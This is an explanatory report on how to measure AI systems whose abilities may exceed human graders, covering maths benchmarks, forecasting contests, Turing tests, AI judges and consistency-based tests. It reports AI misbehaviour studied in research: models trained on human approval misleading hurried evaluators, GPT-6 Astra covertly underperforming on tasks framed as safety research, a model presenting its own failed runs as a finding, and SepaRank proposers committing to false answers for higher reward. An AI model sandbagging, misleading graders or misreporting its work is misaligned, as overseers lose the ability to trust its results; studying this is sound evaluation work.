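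Repeated attempts help with the first difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so luck does not explain those successes. With larger budgets it solved three more, but only in some attempts, and the total cost rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. A reported success rate should therefore come with the budget and the number of attempts as well as the list of problems. The rate also depends on how the machine has to present its answer. When an OpenAI model settled a famous geometry problem posed by Erdős, its written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite.

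Astra did far better on another list of problems. First Proof (2026) gave five systems ten research problems already known to have solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the written answers. Astra solved seven, and a system built around it solved nine. The short known solutions made these problems easier to solve and to mark, so the result gives little indication of how Astra would do on a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

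### Forecasting contests

In forecasting contests, people and machines predict the same events and are scored on what happens. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, AI programs that forecast on their own. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.60 and the professionals gave it 0.73, the bots score about −20.

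For a while the bots showed no clear progress against the professionals. Metaculus reported the bots' average scores as −11.3 and −8.9 for the last two quarters of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 for the first two of 2025. A year later most of the gap had gone. In an early 2026 tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, the professionals were only slightly ahead (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts their lead in the summer at 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. This means the professionals gave the actual outcomes only about a quarter of one per cent more probability than the bots did.

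Despite the tie, either team could be several points better than the other if the summer result was about as uncertain as the one from the second quarter of 2025. The 95 per cent interval for that quarter extended more than eight points on either side of the estimate.

Checking forecasts against events is fair but slow. Suppose every event has a probability of 0.5, and a machine knows this while a person's estimates are always off by 5 percentage points. The machine's Brier score would be better by 0.0025 on average, and by Miller's formula for the length of a test, detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,100 questions. With 297 questions, the person's estimates would have to be off by about 16 points for the difference to be detected reliably. Even if a machine were a much better forecaster than any human, it could take years of tournaments to show it.

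The winner of a single contest may owe a lot to luck. The Metaculus Cup, open to people and bots, has about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Cup in which people took the first two places and an AI came third, and treats the result as a statistical tie. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the first two places in September 2026.

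Rankings also depend on which people the bots face. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Claude-based bot came 33rd against all 1,130 human entrants in the spring 2026 Cup, which put it in the top 3 per cent. It also came 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which put it behind most of them.

Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, whereas the superforecasters rightly ignored some exciting news about the Federal Reserve. Good Judgment sells its superforecasters' work, so it has an interest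 in the outcome, but part of its objection has independent support.

Some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, which forecasters see before answering. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test had done worse than this price, and that none had beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, about 26 of the 527 forecasters on the list would seem to beat the market by luck, given a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm for each. A program that only repeated the price would have done better than most of the forecasters, so a tie between people and machines on these questions may show little more than that both stayed close to the price.

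People also have to write the questions and decide whether an event meets their wording. They prefer questions that will be settled soon. Good Judgment points out that all of Metaculus's contest questions are short-term, so even a clear win for the bots would not show how well they forecast the distant future.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Chess, formal proof and short-term forecasting are convenient tests because examiners can score them without relying on opinion, but this also makes them unrepresentative. Developers can use the same checks in reinforcement learning, so models may get their most effective training on the tasks that are easiest to test. An examiner who assumed a model was equally good at other tasks would then overrate it.

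In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. An experiment at Epoch AI supports this view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index.

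The best reply is that people grade the two kinds of task differently. A machine gets full credit for a proof that no mathematician could have found, but on open-ended work, human graders may mark it down for a good idea they fail to recognise. Part of the gap could then come from the grading, and that part would grow as machines improved, which is again Manheim's argument.

However, the reply doesn't explain the faults that Hong found. The models relied on their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Graders can recognise weaknesses like these without being cleverer than the machine. First Proof found a similar gap within single answers. Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the experts judged the citations adequate in only four of its solutions. Citing earlier work properly is more open-ended than proving a theorem,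 but mathematicians who know their field's literature are well qualified to mark it.

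## Experiments on human and AI graders

The experts who marked Astra's citations knew the literature better than the model did. Graders often lack that advantage, because the work is close to their own level or because they have too little time to check it. Several experiments have measured how well graders judge work in such cases.

### Machines that people take for human

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the imitation game with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 paid online participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

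| Program | Instructions | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% |
| ELIZA (a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s) | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 21% |

The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly replies in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know much about the world.

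By the Elo formula, a win rate of 73 per cent puts GPT-4.5 with the persona about 173 points above the people it played against. Without the persona, the same model is about 100 points below them. The difference of 273 points came from matching the interrogators' idea of a person more closely, not from a gain in intelligence, because the persona added no new abilities and even included instructions to hide some of the model's knowledge. The scores at the bottom of the table are just as hard to interpret as measures of ability, since ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

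Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Small talk was much more common, and the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts mostly concerned writing style and conversational flow. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that it didn't know something an AI should know. A superhuman system would therefore have to conceal much of what it knew to win, just as Turing expected a machine to conceal its skill at arithmetic. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a machine is and does not directly test intelligence.

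The result also depends on the conditions. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025), which used GPT-4 and set no time limit, only one participant mistook the model for a person. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, so a longer game may help interrogators, but GPT-4 is also an older model than GPT-4.5. In *Who are you?* (2026), over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a program. They identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games but in only 60 per cent of the games against programs.

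Jones and Bergen looked for people who were especially good at the game. Neither age, knowledge of language models, nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted success. Tactics mattered more. Interrogators did best when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

### Training on human approval

Human verdicts also shape the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters regularly miss some kinds of error, training may favour answers with those errors.

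Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its answer. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators did not know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

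For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general ratings of chatbots and the other on ratings of answers to this kind of question. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests like these.

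| Task | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong responses accepted before | Wrong responses accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Across the three experiments, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the responses after training, although the share of correct responses hardly changed. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

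On the programming task, the evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. But these programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test an evaluator thought of. In one case, the evaluator's tests caught faults in the earlier model's program, which passed 58 per cent of the full set of tests, but missed those in the trained model's program, which passed only 27 per cent. On the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often.

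This happened with models that had 7 billion parameters and were weak even for 2024, so it does not require a superhuman machine. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so three minutes was not enough to check an argument properly. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to the same questions.

Later work has cast doubt on the role of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training program cut off each passage after fewer than 500 tokens. By their estimate, this removed the information needed to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model never saw the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn to write convincing arguments but can hardly learn to answer correctly.

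Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and rewards no longer rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. The missing text may not have been the only cause of the earlier effect, because the effect was also absent when they cut the passages again but kept their other changes. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short too. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

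This criticism concerns how the models became persuasive and does not change the verdicts that people gave. Without help from AI critics or debates, evaluators accepted more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers on the reading task before RLHF and about two thirds afterwards. The study is therefore good evidence that people in a hurry often approve convincing errors, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF makes errors more convincing. Chandna and colleagues do accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

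### As good as a professional

Clients and managers accept or reject work every day without measuring exactly how good it is. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests AI agents using this kind of decision. It gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often human judges consider the result at least as good as the professional's. When it launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

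This is a large improvement in 13 months, and the projects are work that somebody was willing to pay for. But each project counts only as a success or a failure. A logo that only just matches the designer's counts as much as one that is far better, so neither the 41.3 per cent nor even a perfect score could show how good the successful results were.

A machine with a higher success rate may have a smaller average lead over the professional. Suppose judges could measure quality exactly on a 100-point scale. Machine X beats the professional by an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between projects. Machine Y beats the professional by an average of 20 points, with a standard deviation of 20. If these differences follow a bell curve, X does at least as well as the professional on 99 per cent of projects and Y on only 84 per cent. X would therefore rank first, although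 Y's average lead is 20 times as large. An employer may well prefer X for its consistency, but X is hardly above the human level.

Testers also compare the machine only with the professional who did the job, so matching that person every time would not make it superhuman. Even if they compared it with the best people in each field, the judges would have to recognise work better than those people's.

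Epoch AI tests models on its own work, using a more detailed scale with a similar upper limit. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100 per cent means Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

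Hong and colleagues consider 65 per cent a failure, because Epoch AI would reject or revise an employee's work with that score. They also warn that the score doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to automating the job, since the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. One mistake like this could make a report useless even if it met several of the criteria.

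Once a model meets every criterion, the scale can't measure further improvement. Hong and colleagues removed the basic chart task from Epoch AI's test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt. This is sensible if the aim is to find out what models still can't do, but it makes the average less useful as a record of progress, because models lose marks they had earned. If a model averages 65 per cent on 11 tasks and scores 100 on a twelfth, its overall average is 68, and dropping the twelfth task brings it back to 65.

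In the November round, Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as an Epoch AI contractor would, but not to the standard expected of the company's employees. Whether the models had reached "human level" at this task therefore depended on which group Epoch AI compared them with.

All such scores are only lower bounds on a system's ability when the system does less than it can. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when coding tasks were presented as safety research, but about 16 per cent when matched tasks were presented as capabilities research.

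### How an AI grader can falsely appear superhuman

Human graders are expensive, and AI judges sometimes seem to grade better. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how statistics can create this impression even when the AI judge has no real advantage.

One of their examples uses commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in their code. Six volunteers and GPT-4 had rated 400 messages from 0 to 4 for how well each explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, the volunteers' ratings differed by at least two points. He and his colleagues calculated agreement on these 200 disputed messages with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

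| Comparison on the disputed messages | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The volunteers with one another | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six volunteers | 0.63 |
| One volunteer with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

The first two rows overstate GPT-4's advantage over people, because a pooled rating is an easier target than a single one. The third row gives people nearly the same target by comparing each held-out volunteer with the rest. GPT-4's lead then shrinks from about 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06. On all 400 messages, held-out volunteers scored slightly higher than GPT-4 (0.78 versus 0.75).

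Testing judges only on disputed items can also make one look better than it is. Suppose three graders, Anna, Ben and Carla, each mark 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. An analyst selects the questions on which Anna and Ben disagree. Exactly one of them is right on each question, so on average each is right half the time. Carla is still right 80 per cent of the time, because the analyst ignored her answers when choosing the questions. She therefore seems far better than two graders who are just as good. An AI judge is usually in Carla's position, because researchers use only the human ratings to decide which questions are disputed.

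He and colleagues found the same effect in real ratings of code summaries, which describe in words what code does. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43 in judging whether the content was adequate. They then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. The human "judge" led by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python summaries, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

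The commit messages had enough volunteers for He and colleagues to remove the selection effect by using three to pick the disputed messages and the other three to provide the ratings. GPT-4's lead then fell to 0.03. GPT-4 still had a small, significant advantage of 0.07 when compared with individual volunteers, but that comparison did not correct for how the messages were chosen.

None of the three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, was consistently better than the older judges across the three kinds of rating that He and colleagues studied. On the disputed commit messages, the newer models scored between 0.50 and 0.56, all slightly below the held-out volunteer.

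These results remove some evidence for superhuman graders, but agreement with human ratings can't prove that a grader is superhuman or that no such grader exists. One scale in the study measures how closely a judge agrees with the human raters. A score of 1 equals the raters' level of agreement with one another, and a higher score means closer agreement than that. A system of several cooperating AI agents scored 1.13 for the readability of code. He and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that the system judges readability better than people, partly because the students who rated the code agreed only weakly with one another.

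### When a stricter judge is not a better one

Some verdicts depend less on taste. In tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a database. The agent must follow a written policy, which may require it to refuse a request. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 of these conversations, in which the agent worked for an airline or a shop, and asked AI judges whether the agent had done its job correctly.

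The first judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 per cent of conversations. It passed 92 per cent of the conversations that the benchmark failed, so its consistency did not show that its verdicts were correct.

To find out which verdicts were right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic scores. In 11, the agent changed a record when the policy required it to refuse, for instance by cancelling a reservation the customer was not entitled to cancel. In 55, it did everything correctly. Im then gave the full transcripts to judges of different strengths, with and without the policy.

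| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy made almost no difference to the weaker judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, caught all 11 forbidden changes once it had the policy, but it also marked nearly three quarters of the correct conversations as failures. On a test containing only forbidden changes, it would have received a perfect score, as would a judge that failed every conversation.

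A larger group of conversations better shows how well Sol told good work from bad. The human labellers found 53 in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing a record, including some where it failed to make a necessary change. Without the policy, Sol failed 64 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the fully correct conversations, a difference of 44 points. With the policy, it failed 96 and 73 per cent, a difference of 23 points, so it had become stricter but worse at separating the two groups. Its estimated agreement with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly fell from 74 to 58 per cent, when answering "yes" every time would have given 57 per cent.

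This is one benchmark with few forbidden changes, and the human labels were also imperfect. Im and a colleague from the same organisation labelled the conversations. They initially agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in only 65 per cent of conversations, and in 74 per cent after settling on a more precise criterion. They resolved the remaining disagreements by discussion. People, like machines, therefore had difficulty applying the policy, though the labellers agreed more often about whether the agent had handled the request.

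A simple program did better than Sol at catching forbidden changes without failing correct work. It checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed two of the 55 correct conversations. However, it missed 25 conversations in which a change was needed but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. It also relied on the benchmark's answer key to establish whether a change was needed, so a company using the same check with real customers would have to decide in advance which requests should lead to a change.

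## Experiments with tests that have no answer key

Even the simple program that caught every forbidden change relied on an answer key, and nobody can write one for questions that nobody can answer. Several research groups have therefore designed tests based only on how consistent a machine's answers are with each other, or on how several machines respond to one another.

### Answers that contradict each other

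Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. Nobody can mark either forecast before the tournament, but at least one must be wrong, because a team can't win the cup without getting through the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this reasoning into a general method. The tester finds questions with a relation P that guarantees a relation Q between their true answers. In the example, P is "the first event requires the second" and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". If the machine's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

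Chess suits this method well. The best programs are superhuman, so no person can tell whether a program's rating of a position is right, such as 0.3 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). But a beginner can see that two positions are equivalent and should have the same rating. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which searched 400 positions before giving each rating. This is a small search for a chess program, but almost certainly enough to beat any human.

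| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

Playing the recommended move should leave the rating almost unchanged, because the rating already assumes best play by both sides. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

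Large contradictions like this were rare, but Fluri and colleagues found them more often with a search program that bred new positions from the ones with the largest contradictions. The share of changes above 0.5 rose from 0.05 per cent to between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A failure rate therefore depends on the tester's method as well as on the machine.

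Leela contradicts itself and still beats every human player, so contradictions don't show that a machine is weak overall. A lack of contradictions doesn't show that a machine is strong either, because a program that rated every position 0 would pass all four checks and play badly.

The forecasting experiment used two models from 2023 that were probably worse forecasters than people. Fluri and colleagues asked each model about events and their opposites, about the same event in different words, and about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record. The fourth check used Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The table gives the share of cases in which a model's inconsistency exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

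| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same event in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Each row measures inconsistency differently, so the rows are not comparable. In the first check, answers count as inconsistent if the two probabilities add up to a total that differs from 1 by more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the measure is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 is enough. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did so much worse on the last row. The models can be compared fairly within a row, and GPT-4 was more consistent on every check, though only slightly on Bayes' rule.

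Reducing one kind of inconsistency did not reduce the others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, its failure rate on opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent and its results on Bayes' rule did not improve. A developer could therefore train a model to score well on a known list of checks without making its view of the world more coherent.

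The method also works where people disagree about the right answer. Researchers had GPT-3.5 decide whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail, then decide again with the suspects' criminal records made better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. Hardly anyone would defend both decisions, even though lawyers could argue about either one alone.

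### Consistent and still wrong

By late 2026, leading models rarely contradicted themselves in simple ways. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them, and they passed the simplest checks almost everywhere. A harder check required the models to infer something that the text did not state, such as whether a news source was careful or careless. In separate conversations, Potash asked a model how likely the source was to be careful, how likely a claim was to be true in each case, and how likely the claim was to be true overall. Suppose the model's answers are 0.7 for the source being careful, 0.9 for the claim being true if the source is careful, and 0.5 if it is careless. Its overall answer should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

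GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed the required answer by less than two percentage points on average. The other models were less consistent, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap. Potash had built each question to have a known correct probability, so inconsistency could be compared with error. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this link is arithmetic, since two widely different estimates of one probability can't both be close to the truth. The link was weaker between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but Gemini's answers were nearly twice as far from the truth.

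Inconsistency can also give an early indication of how good a forecaster is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured a model's inconsistency by the profit a trader could make by betting against its forecasts. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, a trader can pay 0.40 for a bet that pays 1 if the Democrats lose, and another 0.40 for a similar bet against the Republicans. At least one party will lose, so the trader gets back at least 1 for 0.80. The possible profit correlated with the models' Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of forecasts and can be calculated only once the outcomes are known.

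Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with forecasts of share prices. The researchers asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B a set of 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of a company and a day. In 48 of the combinations, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1 per cent of the money staked, and in six, at least 1 per cent. The possible profit varied across the 15 models in the study.

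The correlation between consistency and accuracy may not hold once somebody deliberately removes the contradictions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of making GPT-5.1's forecasts consistent. One method adjusted the forecasts to obey all the rules, which improved the Brier score by about 3 per cent. Another used a language model without special training for the task, which also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4 per cent worse. The researchers' own method, a model trained to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts, left between 10 and 18 per cent of the original inconsistency but improved the Brier score by 9 per cent, so the least consistent of these three sets of forecasts was the most accurate.

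### Questions and criticism from rival machines

A machine can contradict itself less than its rivals because it is better at the task or because it is more cautious, so consistency checks give no reliable ranking. Marro and colleagues designed a test that is meant to rank machines even in what they call the post-comprehension regime. Each part of critique-resilient benchmarking replaces a job that people may no longer be able to do:

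- If people cannot write hard enough questions, the models under test write them.
- If nobody can confirm a reference answer, an answer counts as correct unless a rival proves an error in it.
- If people cannot assess a long answer as a whole, they rule only on specific alleged errors.
- If people cannot tell a hard question from a badly posed one, rivals can challenge the question, and a statistical model estimates its difficulty from the results.

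The test has two stages. In the first, one model writes a question and its own answer, and a rival tries to find a fault in either. The question is dropped if it makes no sense or its author's answer is wrong. This discourages models from asking questions they can't answer. In the second stage, the rival answers the question, and the author either accepts the answer or alleges a specific error. The rival wins if the author accepts the answer or fails to prove the allegation. The author wins if the rival gives no answer or the allegation holds.

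One dispute in the experiment concerned an answer about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The critic alleged that the answer used the name "trace norm" for what mathematicians call the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. A person can settle this by looking up two definitions, without checking the rest of the answer. In each dispute, the model that wrote the answer and the model that criticized it first discuss the alleged error for up to five turns each. The models not involved then vote, and people decide only if the vote is not unanimous. In this case GPT-3.5 voted for the answer's author while explaining that the critic was right, so the dispute went to a person.

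The statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, with the difficulty of a question now split into two parts. The probability that the answerer wins is

P = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the average difficulty of the author's questions, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's average. If β = 1, α = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, then β − α − δ is 0.5 and P is 0.62. If the same author writes a much harder question with δ = 1.2, the result is −0.5 and P falls to 0.38. The measure of ability is β, and Marro and colleagues warn against reading α the same way, since a model that writes harder questions is not necessarily a better model.

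They tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, which made 352 questions and 2,464 question-answerer pairs, of which 1,897 remained after the first stage. The ranking by β agreed fairly well with the models' results in three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. Scores fitted to some of the questions predicted the winner on the rest 92 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for always naming the side that wins more often.

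In the main experiment, authors challenged 618 answers. The panel of models unanimously upheld more than nine in ten of these challenges, and only 44 went to people. Including the first stage and earlier trial runs, people ruled on 186 claims, which took them about 90 hours. These graders had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models.

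Marro and colleagues could not test machines that were too advanced for these graders, so they tried weaker judges. They replaced the people with each of the eight models in turn, including GPT-3.5, and the new rankings had correlations of 0.98 to 1 with the originals. But people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results, so replacing them could hardly have changed the rankings, even if the replacements had guessed. The weak models also usually agreed with people on individual claims, which is better evidence than the rankings. Even so, people could settle most of these claims, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the errors became too subtle for any person to recognise.

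A larger weakness is that almost all the winning answers went unchallenged. Answerers won 1,226 times, and in 1,201 of those cases the question's author accepted the answer, so neither the panel nor a person examined it. If the author and the answerer share a mistake, the wrong answer counts as correct. The same problem arises with a faulty answer key that strong systems helped to check, but here each question has only one critic.

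Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can survive criticism without being correct, and that an answer which survives current critics may fail against later ones. A model's score can therefore drop when a sharper critic is added to the test, even if its answers stay the same. The method also needs subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a wrong answer usually contains a specific error that someone can point to, so it would be of little use for the flood defence plan.

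### Questions that divide the field

Marro's test still needs somebody to settle disputes, but SepaRank, which appeared in July 2026, has no referee. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Several other models, the solvers, each state a probability that the answer is yes. Each solver gets a Brier score against the committed answer. The proposer scores higher the further apart the solvers' probabilities are.

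One question in the experiment was whether Windsor, Canada, lies farther south than Detroit. It does, although most of Canada lies north of the United States. Suppose five solvers answer 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The proposer's reward is the variance of these answers, about 0.15. If all five had answered 0.95, the variance would have been 0, so the proposer gets no reward for an easy question. The proposer also gets nothing for a question such as "Am I thinking of an even number?" if every solver sensibly answers 0.5. To get a high reward, the proposer has to find a question that some solvers can answer and others can't, or at least one on which they will disagree. A model's final score gives equal weight to its results as a proposer and as a solver.

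In the SepaRank experiment, 11 models played ten games of 20 rounds. Each model proposed one question per round to five of the others. The experiment was run twice, once with questions in ordinary language and once with short computer programs whose output the solvers had to predict. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 came top in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini came last. In the main comparison, the ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks. To save money, the models were run with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and some did much better when it was allowed.

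The main flaw is that solvers have to predict the answer the proposer committed to, whether or not it is true. If the proposer of the Windsor question had committed to "no", the two solvers who answered 0.95 would have received Brier scores of 0.90, and the least informed solver, who answered 0.1, would have won with a score of 0.01.

Models did this in practice. In the version with programs, the designers could check commitments by running the code, and 87 per cent were true. The false ones earned their proposers 2.4 times as much as the true ones, perhaps because some solvers worked out the program's real output while others expected a trick. GPT-5.5 won and was the least honest proposer. Claude Opus 4.8 committed to the true answer 97.5 per cent of the time, explained most of its programs in helpful comments, and finished lower than the designers had expected.

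Solvers adapted too, because they could see the results of earlier rounds. In a separate run where models wrote out their reasoning, one model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no" as the answer. Qwen 3.7-Max then decided to answer 0.5 to that model's questions, which guarantees a Brier score of 0.25. Another solver planned to give a probability of 1 to a statement it believed was false, because the proposer had always committed to "yes" on such questions. The designers reasonably regard predicting other agents as part of intelligence, but a tester measuring how well a machine understands chemistry would not want the result to depend on it. Running the programs and scoring solvers against the real output would remove the lies, but only for questions that a computer can settle.

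### Whether old benchmarks can validate new tests

The evidence offered for both tests includes their agreement with benchmarks that people wrote. This is a sensible first check, because a new test that disagrees with those benchmarks is probably faulty. But agreement is weak evidence that the test works above the human level, just as a furnace thermometer's agreement with an ordinary one at 50 degrees is weak evidence that it is accurate at 2,000 degrees.

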